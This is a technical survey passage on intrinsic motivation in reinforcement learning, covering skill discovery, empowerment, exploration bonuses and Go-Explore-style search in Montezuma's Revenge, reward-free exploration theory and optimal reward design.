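*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), or VIC, measures the difference between skills by where they end. Two skills that lead to very similar states count as one, however different the actions were. The method repeats five steps:

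1. It draws a skill code at random.
2. The agent acts with that code until the skill ends.
3. A classifier looks at the first and last states and estimates the probability of each code.
4. The agent receives a reward that depends on the probability of the code it used.
5. The policy trains to increase the reward, and the classifier trains to guess more accurately.

The reward is

r_int = log₂ q(z|s₀,s_f) − log₂ p(z)

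Here q is the probability the classifier gives the code after seeing the first state s₀ and the final state s_f, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With eight equally likely codes, the reward is 3 bits if the classifier is certain of the right code, 2 bits if it gives that code a probability of 1/2, and 0 bits if it gives all eight the same probability. *IR-VIC* (2019) derives this reward as a lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and the final state. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) interprets that mutual information as the number of distinct skills the agent can perform, so 3 bits correspond to eight skills.

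*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed a widely used variant called DIAYN. As *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) explains, DIAYN's classifier uses every state a skill visits, while VIC's uses only the first and last. DIAYN can therefore tell running in a circle from standing still, which VIC would treat as the same skill when both end where they began.

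DIAYN's simulated robots learned skills such as walking and jumping without any task reward, and in several benchmarks one of these skills solved the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also used the skills as a starting point for further training. This is good evidence that a search for recognisable behaviour can produce useful skills, but someone still has to find the one that suits a given task.

Kwon (2020) points out in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that when the list of codes is fixed, its length caps the empowerment the agent can reach. Eight codes, for example, can carry at most 3 bits. Using all codes equally often can lower empowerment further. With two equally likely codes, the agent with the lamp gets 0.31 bits instead of 0.32. A code that can take any value between 0 and 1 avoids both problems, since training can assign 60% of the range to the useless button and 40% to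 the other.

The classifier can also discourage exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that when a skill leads somewhere new, the reward falls because the classifier hasn't yet learned to associate that place with the skill. An agent with eight reliable skills in one room might receive a reward of 3 bits for staying there and almost nothing for its first step outside. It may then stay in the room and rely on small differences between skills that the classifier already recognises.

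Two later methods, METRA (short for "metric-aware abstraction") and contrastive successor features, encourage the agent to travel further. They treat the skill code as a direction on a map that a neural network learns. If φ(s) is the position of state s on the map, a step earns approximately

r_int = z·(φ(s′) − φ(s))

The reward for each step is the distance moved in the direction of the code z. If z is (1, 0), a step from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.3) earns 0.6. The rewards add up to the net distance moved in that direction, so moving back and forth earns nothing overall. Contrastive successor features learns its map by training a classifier to pick out the code the agent used from others drawn at random.

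### The empowerment of a state and of a set of skills

Skill discovery and empowerment are closely related but measure different things. Potential empowerment, the quantity Klyubin and his colleagues defined, is a property of a state. Effective empowerment depends on the particular set of skills used from that state, and can't be higher than the state's potential empowerment.

Suppose the agent on the open grid has four skills, each moving it two cells in a different direction. Their effective empowerment is 2 bits, while the potential empowerment of the cell is 3.7 bits. In a corner, two of the skills run into walls and leave the agent where it started, so their effective empowerment is only 1.5 bits. The agent could increase its effective empowerment by learning more skills or by leaving the corner.

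VIC and DIAYN train an agent to learn a set of distinct skills, which is a different aim from seeking states where many skills are available. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al.) compares the two aims using a hiker on a mountain. A policy that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because many trails start from it. The skills are the different trails down.

The same paper gives a precise sense in which such places are central. Each skill leads to some distribution over future states. Potential empowerment equals the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any of these distributions and a single reference distribution, chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. In one small experiment, parts of a grid were open only to an agent carrying a key. The agent fetched the key and took it to the middle of the room, where it had more options than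 it would have had there without the key. In another grid, which had a wall with a narrow opening, the opening was the most empowered place when the agent looked far ahead.

Researchers can also use effective empowerment to evaluate agents that someone else has trained. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using it to detect abilities that tests with fixed goals miss. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research fellowship, effective empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance in language games and web browsing. The correlation doesn't show that training an agent for empowerment would improve its performance.

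### Two policies in one agent

*Scaling Empowered Agents* brings the two measures together in a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). One policy learns skills, and the other looks for places where those skills work well. Each episode of training has two stages:

1. The potential policy, which has no skill code, acts for the first 100 steps.
2. The agent draws a random code and follows the skill policy for the rest of the episode.

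The classifier behind the skill policy builds on contrastive successor features. It compares states separated by a random number of steps, rather than consecutive states, so that it learns to recognise lasting effects. The classifier's score is the skill policy's reward. The policy also learns to predict the return it will get from any state with any code.

SEE uses these predictions to estimate empowerment. For each state, it draws eight random codes and averages the skill policy's predicted returns for them. The potential policy receives this average as its reward, so it learns to go to states where many different skills would be easy to recognise.

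The two stages matter because a large world has too many states for an agent to learn skills in all of them. SEE learns skills only in places the potential policy has reached, and better skills then give that policy a better estimate to follow. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies from the same starting point without switching between them, the potential policy no longer reliably found the right places.

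In theory, the estimate never exceeds the true empowerment, and alternating between the two kinds of training never makes the skills worse. The proof of improvement assumes a perfectly trained classifier, and according to the paper, such assumptions fail with real neural networks. Measuring empowerment also conflicts with exploring, because expressing the classifier's score in bits requires SEE to subtract a term that discourages visits to new places. SEE leaves this term out for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50% and applies it fully for the last 20%.

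### Ants, blocks and Crafter

Ji and her co-authors tested SEE on a simulated four-legged ant, a gripper with three cubes and Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game Crafter. Crafter resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. In each test, the researchers chose which parts of the state the classifier could use.

| Test | What the classifier saw | Potential policy | Skills |
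|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers describing the ant and a ball | Walked to the centre of the arena | Spread out from the centre |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Walked to the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| Blocks | The positions of the three cubes | Moved the gripper behind the cubes and stayed there | Knocked the cubes in different directions |
| Crafter | The player's inventory | Gathered materials and made tools | Built, mined and made more tools |

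Each test with the ant ran for 500 million steps, and each test with the blocks ran for 100 million. In the first three tests, the researchers compared SEE with two earlier ways to maximise potential empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's method and LatentGCE. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the world in which a formula gives the empowerment directly. Both earlier methods consider only fixed action sequences.

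Neither LatentGCE nor Mohamed and Rezende's method moved the ant to the centre of the arena. The LatentGCE agent sometimes reached the ball, but then kicked it into a corner, where it is harder to control. Both agents disturbed the blocks without staying near them. No complete code for either method was public, so the researchers had to write much of it themselves. When they tested it on a pendulum and a ball in a box, only LatentGCE found the most empowered states, which matched an earlier paper's results. The comparison therefore seems fair to LatentGCE in simple settings, though LatentGCE might have performed better in the larger ones if it had been better adapted to them.

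Crafter was the hardest test. The agent received 1,345 numbers at each step and could choose from 17 actions. The game defines 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, which the researchers counted but never rewarded. After a billion steps, SEE consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode. Ji et al. report that the best earlier result for intrinsic rewards, with the same amount of training, was about 5.5.

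That lead is less certain than it looks, partly because the figure of 5.5 comes from another paper and SEE used more simulation than its step count suggests. To train the classifier in Crafter, SEE copied the game at the moment of switching and ran new skills from the copies, which added 0.9 steps for every reported step. A physical robot could not do this, because nobody can copy its surroundings.

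The agent's behaviour matches what earlier researchers had predicted from small examples. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make a sword and a pickaxe. It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it surrounded itself with plants and tables when enemies appeared, which the researchers describe as building a house. They also report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but never learned the more complex crafting.

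The evidence for these behaviours is mainly pictures of selected episodes, although building appears in all five training runs. Placing a table or a plant also uses materials, which changes the inventory and helps the classifier identify the skill. Some of the walls may therefore have been a by-product of using materials rather than a response to danger.

Empowerment and achievements were also only weakly related. When Ji and colleagues left out the term that discourages exploration throughout training, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, its best result, but its predicted returns no longer estimated empowerment. When they included the term throughout, the agent unlocked far fewer. With another version of the classifier, the agent unlocked many achievements even though its empowerment estimate collapsed. Part of SEE's success in Crafter may therefore come from skills that push the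 agent to explore rather than from its ability to find empowered states.

### Cheap ways to gain bits

An agent can raise its empowerment without learning to do anything that people would notice. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves this with a world in which each of K skills makes the agent jump to a different target state and stay there. The agent's empowerment is then γ·log₂ K bits, where γ is the discount factor, no matter how close together the targets are. If space is continuous and the agent can measure positions perfectly, neither the number of skills nor the empowerment has a limit.

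Suppose γ is 0.95 and a robot has 1,024 skills, each of which moves its fingertip to a different point within a millimetre of the same spot. Its empowerment is 9.5 bits. A second robot has only two skills, which take it to opposite ends of a 10-metre room, so its empowerment is 0.95 bits. If a task's reward increases by up to one point for each metre in the right direction, the second robot's choice of skill can change its expected reward by 9.5 points, while the first robot's choice changes it by less than 0.002. The first robot has ten times the empowerment of the second but can barely affect its reward.

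*Scaling Empowered Agents* reports the same problem in practice. In the test with the ant and all 42 numbers, one version of the classifier learned to recognise tiny changes in the ant's state, so estimated empowerment was high even though the ant hardly moved under the potential policy. A more flexible classifier also raised the ant's estimated empowerment but made its behaviour worse. When the same classifier received only data about the ball, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.

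Sensor noise offers a partial remedy. If the fingertip's measured position is off by about a centimetre each time, nobody can reliably distinguish targets a millimetre apart. SEE therefore adds small random errors to the states given to its classifier in the ant and block tests. The designer must choose the size of these errors, which sets the smallest change that counts.

### Who decides what counts?

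The choice of variables in Crafter had a larger effect. The policies had access to everything in the game, but the classifier received only the 12 items a player can carry. Ji and her co-authors explain that they didn't want the agent to seek control over its health, hunger or thirst, because learning full control over health would include learning to reduce it.

This choice gave the agent much of the knowledge it might otherwise have had to learn. Crafter's 12 items are materials, saplings and tools, and getting each one earns an achievement. Four more achievements come from placing a stone, plant, table or furnace, which uses up items. So 16 of the 22 achievements directly change the classifier's input. An agent that learns to change its inventory in many recognisable ways will unlock several of them almost automatically.

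The two ant tests show how much the learned skills depend on the classifier's input. The ant had the same body and nearly the same arena in both, yet it learned to kick the ball only when that input was limited to the ball. The researchers did not specify a task in either test, but limiting the input to the ball made kicking it the only way to earn reward.

Choosing variables is much less work than writing a reward for every tool, and the agent had to discover that wood leads to tables and tables lead to pickaxes. The Crafter result is good evidence that empowerment can organise a long chain of steps once someone has chosen the variables that matter. It does little to show that an agent would find those variables on its own, and the experiments did not test whether the agent's skills helped it learn new tasks.

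An agent might be able to learn, in part, which features to represent. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* shows that maximising empowerment leads an agent to represent its surroundings without the features that are irrelevant to control. In principle, this representation would omit passing clouds or static on a screen. But it would keep a robot's twitching fingers, because the robot has complete control over them.

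## Exploration bonuses in games with rare rewards

Researchers first tested many of the drives described so far on a large scale by adding them as bonuses to video game scores. The game that mattered most to them was Montezuma's Revenge.

### What the first room requires

To leave the first room, as Bellemare and colleagues describe it, a player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. According to Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), reaching the key alone takes about 70 decisions. Each decision is a choice among 18 joystick actions, so if only one sequence of 70 actions worked, random play would find it about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts. The real odds are much better, but still very poor for ε-greedy exploration. Lintunen and Machado report that Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the best-known early method for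 learning Atari games from the screen, typically scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

The rest of the game is no easier. To finish the first level, a player must visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms, collect at least three of its four keys, and save two of those keys until near the end. An agent that opens every door it comes to will therefore get stuck. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next, and that a standard planning algorithm also scores 0.

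### Novelty within and across episodes

Bonuses based on pseudo-counts, which estimate how often an agent has seen similar pictures, were the first to make a large difference. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents using pseudo-counts scored up to 6,600 points with 100 million frames of training. The usual reference score for a human player is 4,753.

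RND rewards the agent for reaching screens where a trained network can't yet predict the output of a fixed, random network. It later averaged 8,152 points, and its best runs completed the first level. But it used 1.97 billion frames, almost twenty times as many as pseudo-counts, so comparing their scores doesn't show which bonus is better.

Both bonuses shrink as training continues. Once an agent has crossed the first room thousands of times, it earns almost nothing for crossing it again, although it must do so to reach anything new. *Never Give Up* (2020) deals with this by multiplying two measures of novelty:

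r_int = r_episode · α

Here r_episode is high when the current state differs from every state in a memory of the current episode. The memory stores each state as features computed by an inverse model like ICM's. The value of r_episode for a state drops as soon as the agent has visited it and recovers at the start of the next episode. The factor α comes from the RND error and changes slowly throughout training.

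Suppose r_episode is 1 when the agent first enters a room in an episode and 0.1 when it re-enters, and α is 3 for a room it has seldom reached and 1 for a familiar one. Multiplying the two gives a bonus of 3 for first entering the seldom-reached room and 0.3 for stepping out and back in. The familiar room still earns 1 on the first visit of each episode, so the agent is still rewarded for passing through it.

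The same agent learns several policies, some of which weight the bonus heavily and others little or not at all. *Agent57* (2020) adds a controller that chooses among these policies during training, based on which is working best. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark.

Agent57 needed a lot of practice to reach its scores. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists them after 90 billion frames, or about 48 years of play. In the game Alien, Agent57 scored 252,890 by then but only 3,094 after the first billion frames. MEME, the agent the paper introduces, scored 83,683 in the same game after a billion frames.

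Such systems are also hard to reproduce. Never Give Up had no official code, so Hou and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their version earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps. Their own learning-progress bonus produced its first real results within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

### Returning before exploring

An agent that explores through its policy has to play its way back to the edge of what it knows before it can try anything new. If ten rooms lie in between and it survives each with a probability of 90%, it gets there in only 35% of its attempts. Go-Explore removes this obstacle by saving states and returning to them directly. Its search repeats four steps:

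1. It chooses a cell, which is a group of similar states, from an archive.
2. It restores the game to a saved state in that cell.
3. It takes random actions from there.
4. It adds any new cells it reaches to the archive.

Go-Explore therefore needs no curiosity reward. It still weights cells to choose which to return to, but it trains no policy to maximise those weights. In the version that uses knowledge of the game, a cell consists of the level, the room, the keys held and a rough position, all read from the game's memory. *TopoExplore* (2026), which still uses these cells, states that a cell's weight is divided by ten for each level it lies behind the furthest one reached, so the search concentrates on the latest level.

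The search produces a sequence of states and actions that may fail if anything changes. A second phase uses this sequence to train a policy. The agent starts near the end of the sequence and learns to match its score from there, then repeats this from earlier and earlier points until it can play from the beginning.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without knowledge of the game. Including that knowledge in its cells raised the average about 15-fold, to 666,474, and its best run completed 1,441 levels. According to the paper, the best earlier average for methods using intrinsic rewards was about 11,500.

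A later version beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the software had to be fixed for this to happen, because the score rolled over when it passed a million, which appeared to the agent as a loss of a million points. The paper also describes tests of a variant that returns to cells with a learned policy instead of restoring them. That agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards faster, since losing a life didn't reduce its score.

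### The methods of 2026

Restoring saved states remains the most effective approach. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines it with RND in Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), which runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. In each round, GowU picks a random action for each copy and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. If a copy loses a life, GowU overwrites it with the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group. Scores are often tied when rewards are rare, so GowU breaks ties by choosing the copy whose image has the largest RND error. If every copy in a group loses a life, the group goes back one to three checkpoints.

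After 400 million frames, this search had found sequences worth 98,249 points on average over 100 runs. Policies trained backwards from these sequences for 15 to 20 billion frames averaged 196,312 points. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed RND and chose the surviving copy at random, the search did not complete the first level. The search therefore needed a measure of novelty, even though no policy was trained to maximise it.

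The GowU paper argues that training a policy to seek a bonus is the inefficient part of curiosity. The scores are consistent with that view but can't prove it, because the agents with bonuses were not allowed to restore saved states. The paper also describes GowU as free of game-specific knowledge, which is almost true. The exception is a detector written for a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that let the agent trade the same key for points forever.

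Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays a single copy of the game and never restores a state. It learns a map that places states near each other when they occur close together in time. It then trains ten skills, each with an intrinsic reward for moving as far as possible in one direction on the map, much as METRA does. A separate network, trained on the game's score with no intrinsic reward added, chooses at each point between the 18 joystick actions and the ten skills.

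| Method | Score | Training and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, 2016 | 6,600 | 100 million frames |
| RND, 2018 | 8,152 | 1.97 billion frames |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 43,763 | Restored saved states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, 2019 | 666,474 | Restored saved states, cells based on rooms and keys |
| MEME, 2022 | 9,429 | Up to 1 billion frames |
| BYOL-Hindsight (a prediction-error bonus), 2023 | About 14,500 | Bonus designed to ignore randomness |
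| GowU, 2026 | 196,312 | Restored saved states, 400 million frames per search, then 15 to 20 billion |
| Wayfarer, 2026 | 4,187 | 200 million frames, one copy of the game |

Most of these scores come from games with "sticky actions", where a quarter of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one. Go-Explore searched a fully predictable version of the game, which made its search easier.

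### Sixty games under equal conditions

Comparisons like this one mix the effect of a bonus with the effects of the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the rules of the test. Ali Taïga and colleagues controlled for these other factors by giving every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions, usually averaging five runs. As is common, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then used the same settings in all 60 Atari games. They also tested two methods that use no bonus, ε-greedy exploration and noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise to the agent's weights.

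| Exploration method | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Private Eye | Venture | Games won against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 780 | 1,999 | 26,039 | 1,592 | – |
| RND | 5,199 | 1,246 | 19,422 | 1,555 | 25 |
| Pseudo-counts, original density model | 5,028 | 1,442 | 5,277 | 1,356 | 18 |
| Pseudo-counts, neural density model | 4,652 | 1,338 | 12,211 | 1,537 | 24 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 1,333 | 26,364 | 1,556 | 22 |
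| Noisy networks | 2,435 | 1,338 | 4,340 | 1,646 | 44 |

The last column counts the games, out of 60, in which a method's average score was higher than that of ε-greedy. A bonus with no effect would beat ε-greedy in about 30. All four bonuses did so in fewer. Many of the differences in score are small enough to be chance, but some are not. In Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy 12,578, while in Seaquest, the original pseudo-counts scored 27,028 and ε-greedy 16,045. Noisy networks were much less useful in Montezuma's Revenge than RND or pseudo-counts, but they improved the score in nearly three quarters of all games.

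Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture belong to a group of seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge, that researchers had classified as hard to explore because rewards are rare. If bonuses solved the problem of rare rewards in general, they should have helped in these three games too. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, had already reported that bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy in five of the six games other than Montezuma's Revenge. The games had been classified as hard to explore because DQN did badly in them, and Rainbow was a better learner than DQN.

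Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much in other games. They retuned RND and the original pseudo-counts on five easier games, and scores rose in some of those five but not in easy games outside the set. The second was that 200 million frames of training were too few. They extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and several easy ones. On the hard games, most scores levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge improved.

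These results suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. It stores past experience and replays surprising events more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without returning to it many times. A bonus might still help a weaker learner. The study also left out the other techniques that RND's inventors had used with their bonus. That is the right choice for comparing bonuses, but it means the study did not test the complete RND agent.

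Rainbow with RND had averaged about a thousand points more than Wayfarer in Montezuma's Revenge several years earlier, with the same number of frames and sticky actions. However, Wayfarer used the same settings for ten difficult games and averaged 34,418 in Private Eye, well above every method in the table. The comparison between studies is also rough, because Rainbow without a bonus averaged 40 points in Montezuma's Revenge in Lintunen and Machado's results, but 780 or 2,435 in the earlier study, depending on how it explored.

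### When the map changes

Montezuma's Revenge has the same map every time, so an agent can succeed by learning one route. Sticky actions disturb the agent's timing but don't change the map. Other test environments, such as MiniGrid and NetHack, generate a new level for each episode. MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and NetHack is a dungeon game.

In games with generated levels, Go-Explore could search one dungeon thoroughly, but the sequence of actions it found would lead into walls in the next. Counting how often each exact screen has appeared also gives little direction, because every layout is new. The episodic half of Never Give Up suits these games better because it rewards the agent for covering the current level and starts again with the next, but it doesn't identify which parts of the level matter.

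Mhammedi and Cohan's experiments with a simulated robot hand give some idea of how much harder the problem becomes when conditions vary. In one task, the hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, and both positions varied. The search held them fixed and received one extra reward for touching the ball. It typically found a successful sequence within about 70,000 frames. Training a policy that worked for varied positions typically took about 222 million frames, some 3,000 times as many, and the resulting policies succeeded in 95% of attempts. A better search would therefore have saved very little of the total effort on this task.

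### A high score and a general skill

Each agent in these experiments was trained on the score of the same game it was tested on. Even Agent57's results come from 57 separate agents, one for each game. A good result therefore shows that the exploration method helped the agent find a reward someone had already specified, which is useful when that reward is rare, but not what the agent could do with a different goal, such as collecting torches in Montezuma's Revenge or reaching a particular room without using a key.

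The search methods weaken the link further. GowU beats every bonus in the table by a wide margin, yet its search keeps only the saved states, not the actions it took. All the skill comes from later training on the game's score. An agent can therefore explore very well without learning anything reusable while exploring.

Wayfarer provides the closest thing to evidence that skills can be reused. Lintunen and Machado took skills learned in the first 0.4% of training, when the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and ran them in rooms it had never entered. One skill still moved right and climbed down ladders. Another moved left and used ropes, including a pole that resembled one. Both avoided the deadly skulls. These are two selected examples in rooms built from the same few objects, and the researchers call their evidence anecdotal. They did not measure whether an agent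 with these skills would learn a new task faster than one without them.

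## Why practice without a task might or might not yield general skill

The main theoretical argument for practising before a task exists is that much of what an agent learns about its environment stays true when its task changes. A new reward changes which actions are worth taking, but not where a corridor leads or whether a door opens when pushed. An agent that knew the result of every action in every state could calculate a good policy for any reward without further trial and error.

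### Explore once, then plan for any reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) turns the argument into a theorem about how many episodes of practice without reward an agent needs. The agent first acts for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records what happens. It then has to stop acting and receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible. From its records, it must compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

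Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each state and time step, it makes up a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It runs these policies in random order and records every transition. When a policy reaches its target, it picks an action at random, so that the agent tries all of them.
3. It counts the transitions to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
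4. Once a reward function arrives, it plans in this estimated model.

The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy reaches a room only once in a million episodes, the room hardly affects the average return, whatever reward it contains.

With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs about

H⁵·S²·A/ε² episodes

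Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs an amount of data at least on the order of H²·S²·A/ε². For a single reward known in advance, the figure is H²·S·A/ε², so preparing for every possible reward multiplies the data needed by about S, the number of states.

The extra factor of S arises because an agent that knows the reward can summarise the result of an action in one number, the average value of the next state. Without a known reward, the agent must estimate the probability of each of the S possible next states, which takes about S times as much data.

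Learning N tasks separately takes about N times as much data as learning one, so these rates suggest that in a grid of 100 cells, exploring once without rewards would start to need less data at roughly 100 tasks. This comparison covers only the worst case and ignores the different powers of H in the two rates. Jin and colleagues leave open whether an agent could use less data if it had to prepare for only a small, fixed set of rewards.

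The dependence on S² makes full coverage impossible in a large world. A room with 30 light switches has about a billion states, so S² is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At a million episodes per second, running that many episodes would take about 36,500 years, even before multiplying by the other factors. Adding one more switch would increase the time to about 146,000 years.

A person could learn the switches in a few minutes, because each one works the same way whatever the others are doing. An algorithm can also use this kind of regularity. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies worlds whose transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. Its algorithm rewards the agent for visiting situations where the agent's estimates are still uncertain. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports that one such setting requires an amount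 of data on the order of d³·H⁶/ε², where d is the number of features. This amount doesn't depend on the number of states, so with 100 features, d³ is a million whether the world has a thousand states or a trillion. But the agent has to start with suitable features, and the guarantee fails if the world's rules don't fit them.

Because Barto values prediction only as a means to control, he doubts that an agent needs a complete model. Small local models of the regularities that matter for particular skills would be enough. The agent then doesn't need to visit every state, but it must somehow know which regularities will matter later.

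The theorem shows that exploration without a task can prepare an agent for every task in a small world. It gives less support to the drives in the previous sections, because the algorithm works through a long list of target states instead of following any of those drives. Jin and colleagues also analyse an agent that earns a reward for reaching states it has not yet visited often enough, much like an agent with a novelty bonus. This agent also ends up covering the world, but their proof guarantees this only after far more episodes.

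### Three states and four policies

An agent could also prepare by learning a set of skills and later choosing or adapting one. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask which skills an agent acquires if it maximises the mutual information between its skill and the states it visits, as DIAYN does approximately. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, giving later steps less weight.

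Suppose a hall lies between a left room and a right room. The agent starts in the hall and has to enter one of the rooms. Once in a room, it can stay or go back to the hall. With a discount factor of 0.5, four policies matter:

| Policy | Left room | Hall | Right room | Learned as a skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Yes |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
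| Go back and forth on the left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | No |
| Go back and forth on the right | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No |

A triangle can represent this, with corners that stand for spending all the time in the left room, the hall or the right room. Each policy is a point in the triangle, and the four policies above are the corners of a four-sided shape inside it. By mixing these policies, the agent can reach any point within the shape but none outside it.

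If a reward depends only on the state, one of the shape's corners always has the highest average reward, and every corner is best for some reward. For example, if the reward is 1 in the hall and 0.1 in the left room, going back and forth between them gives a weighted average of 0.70 per step, while going left and staying there gives 0.55.

The mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the skills from their average, so maximising it selects the corners farthest from that average. Here the agent learns to go left and stay, and to go right and stay. The average of these two skills is 1/4 on the left, 1/2 in the hall and 1/4 on the right, and each skill diverges from it by 0.5 bits. Going back and forth diverges by only 0.42 bits, so using it as a skill would lower the mutual information. The agent therefore learns only two distinct skills, however many skill codes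 it has. If a later task gives a reward of 1 for being in the hall, both skills get 0.5, while the best policy gets 0.67.

The gap can be much wider in larger worlds. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the agent learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, unless an unusual number of corners are exactly the same distance from the average. But the shape can have up to A^S corners, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for as many as 1,048,576 policies, each of which is best for some reward. Trying every skill and keeping the best one will therefore often miss the best policy for a given reward.

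The average of the skills is more useful than this suggests. Suppose an agent starts from some distribution over states, learns what the reward is and moves to a new distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues define its cost as

regret + D(new‖start)

Regret is the reward the agent loses by not behaving optimally, and D is the divergence of its new distribution from its starting one. In the example, an agent that starts from the average can move straight to the best corner for any reward, with zero regret and a divergence of at most 0.5 bits. If it started by always going left, D would be infinite for any policy that visits the right room. According to the theorem, the average of the skills is the starting point with the lowest sum of regret and D under the worst possible reward.

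This result assumes that the number of states is finite, that rewards depend only on the state, and that each skill can be any policy, whereas real skills usually share one neural network. The strongest assumption is that the difficulty of adapting can be measured by how far the agent's behaviour has to move, rather than by how many attempts the move takes. To change directly where it spends its time, an agent would have to know how each adjustment to its network affects the states it visits, and learning that would probably require more exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation idealised.

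The theorem therefore gives skill discovery a precise purpose, but does not establish how much faster a real agent would learn a new task. A starting point that is good for the worst-case reward may be poor for the rewards an agent actually meets. If 99 of every 100 later tasks took place in the left room, the agent would do better to start by going left.

### A better reward than the goal itself

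A designer who knows something about the later tasks can use that knowledge in choosing the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the fitness function by which someone judges its whole life. They define the optimal reward as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history while it learns from a reward function r, and F is the fitness of that history. The average is over the environments the agent might face. Finding r* means letting agents learn from many reward functions and keeping the function that leads to the highest average fitness.

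Singh and colleagues did this in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between environments but stayed fixed during an agent's life. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After drinking, an agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

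The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each giving fixed values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 in reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, agents drank often but ate too little. Agents that earned a positive reward when not hungry, and zero otherwise, did very badly.

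With unlimited time, Q-learning would find the best policy for a reward based on hunger alone, including the trips to the water. The penalty helps because the agent's life is short and it learns slowly. Barto cites later experiments by Sorg, Singh and Lewis to support the view that a well-chosen reward can make up for a lack of information, time or learning ability. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) examines how to design rewards for such limited agents.

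The best reward in this experiment penalized thirst. That penalty stays the same however much the agent learns, so it is not a form of curiosity. The experiment shows more generally that training a limited agent directly on its goal can be a mistake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's whole history, so the same framework also covers novelty bonuses.

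The penalty worked because thirst prevented eating in every environment. In a world where thirst had no effect on eating, the penalty would have sent agents on useless trips. The position of the food varied, so the agents had to learn it for themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) applies the same idea without a central measure of fitness. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and those that find enough food live longer and have more offspring.

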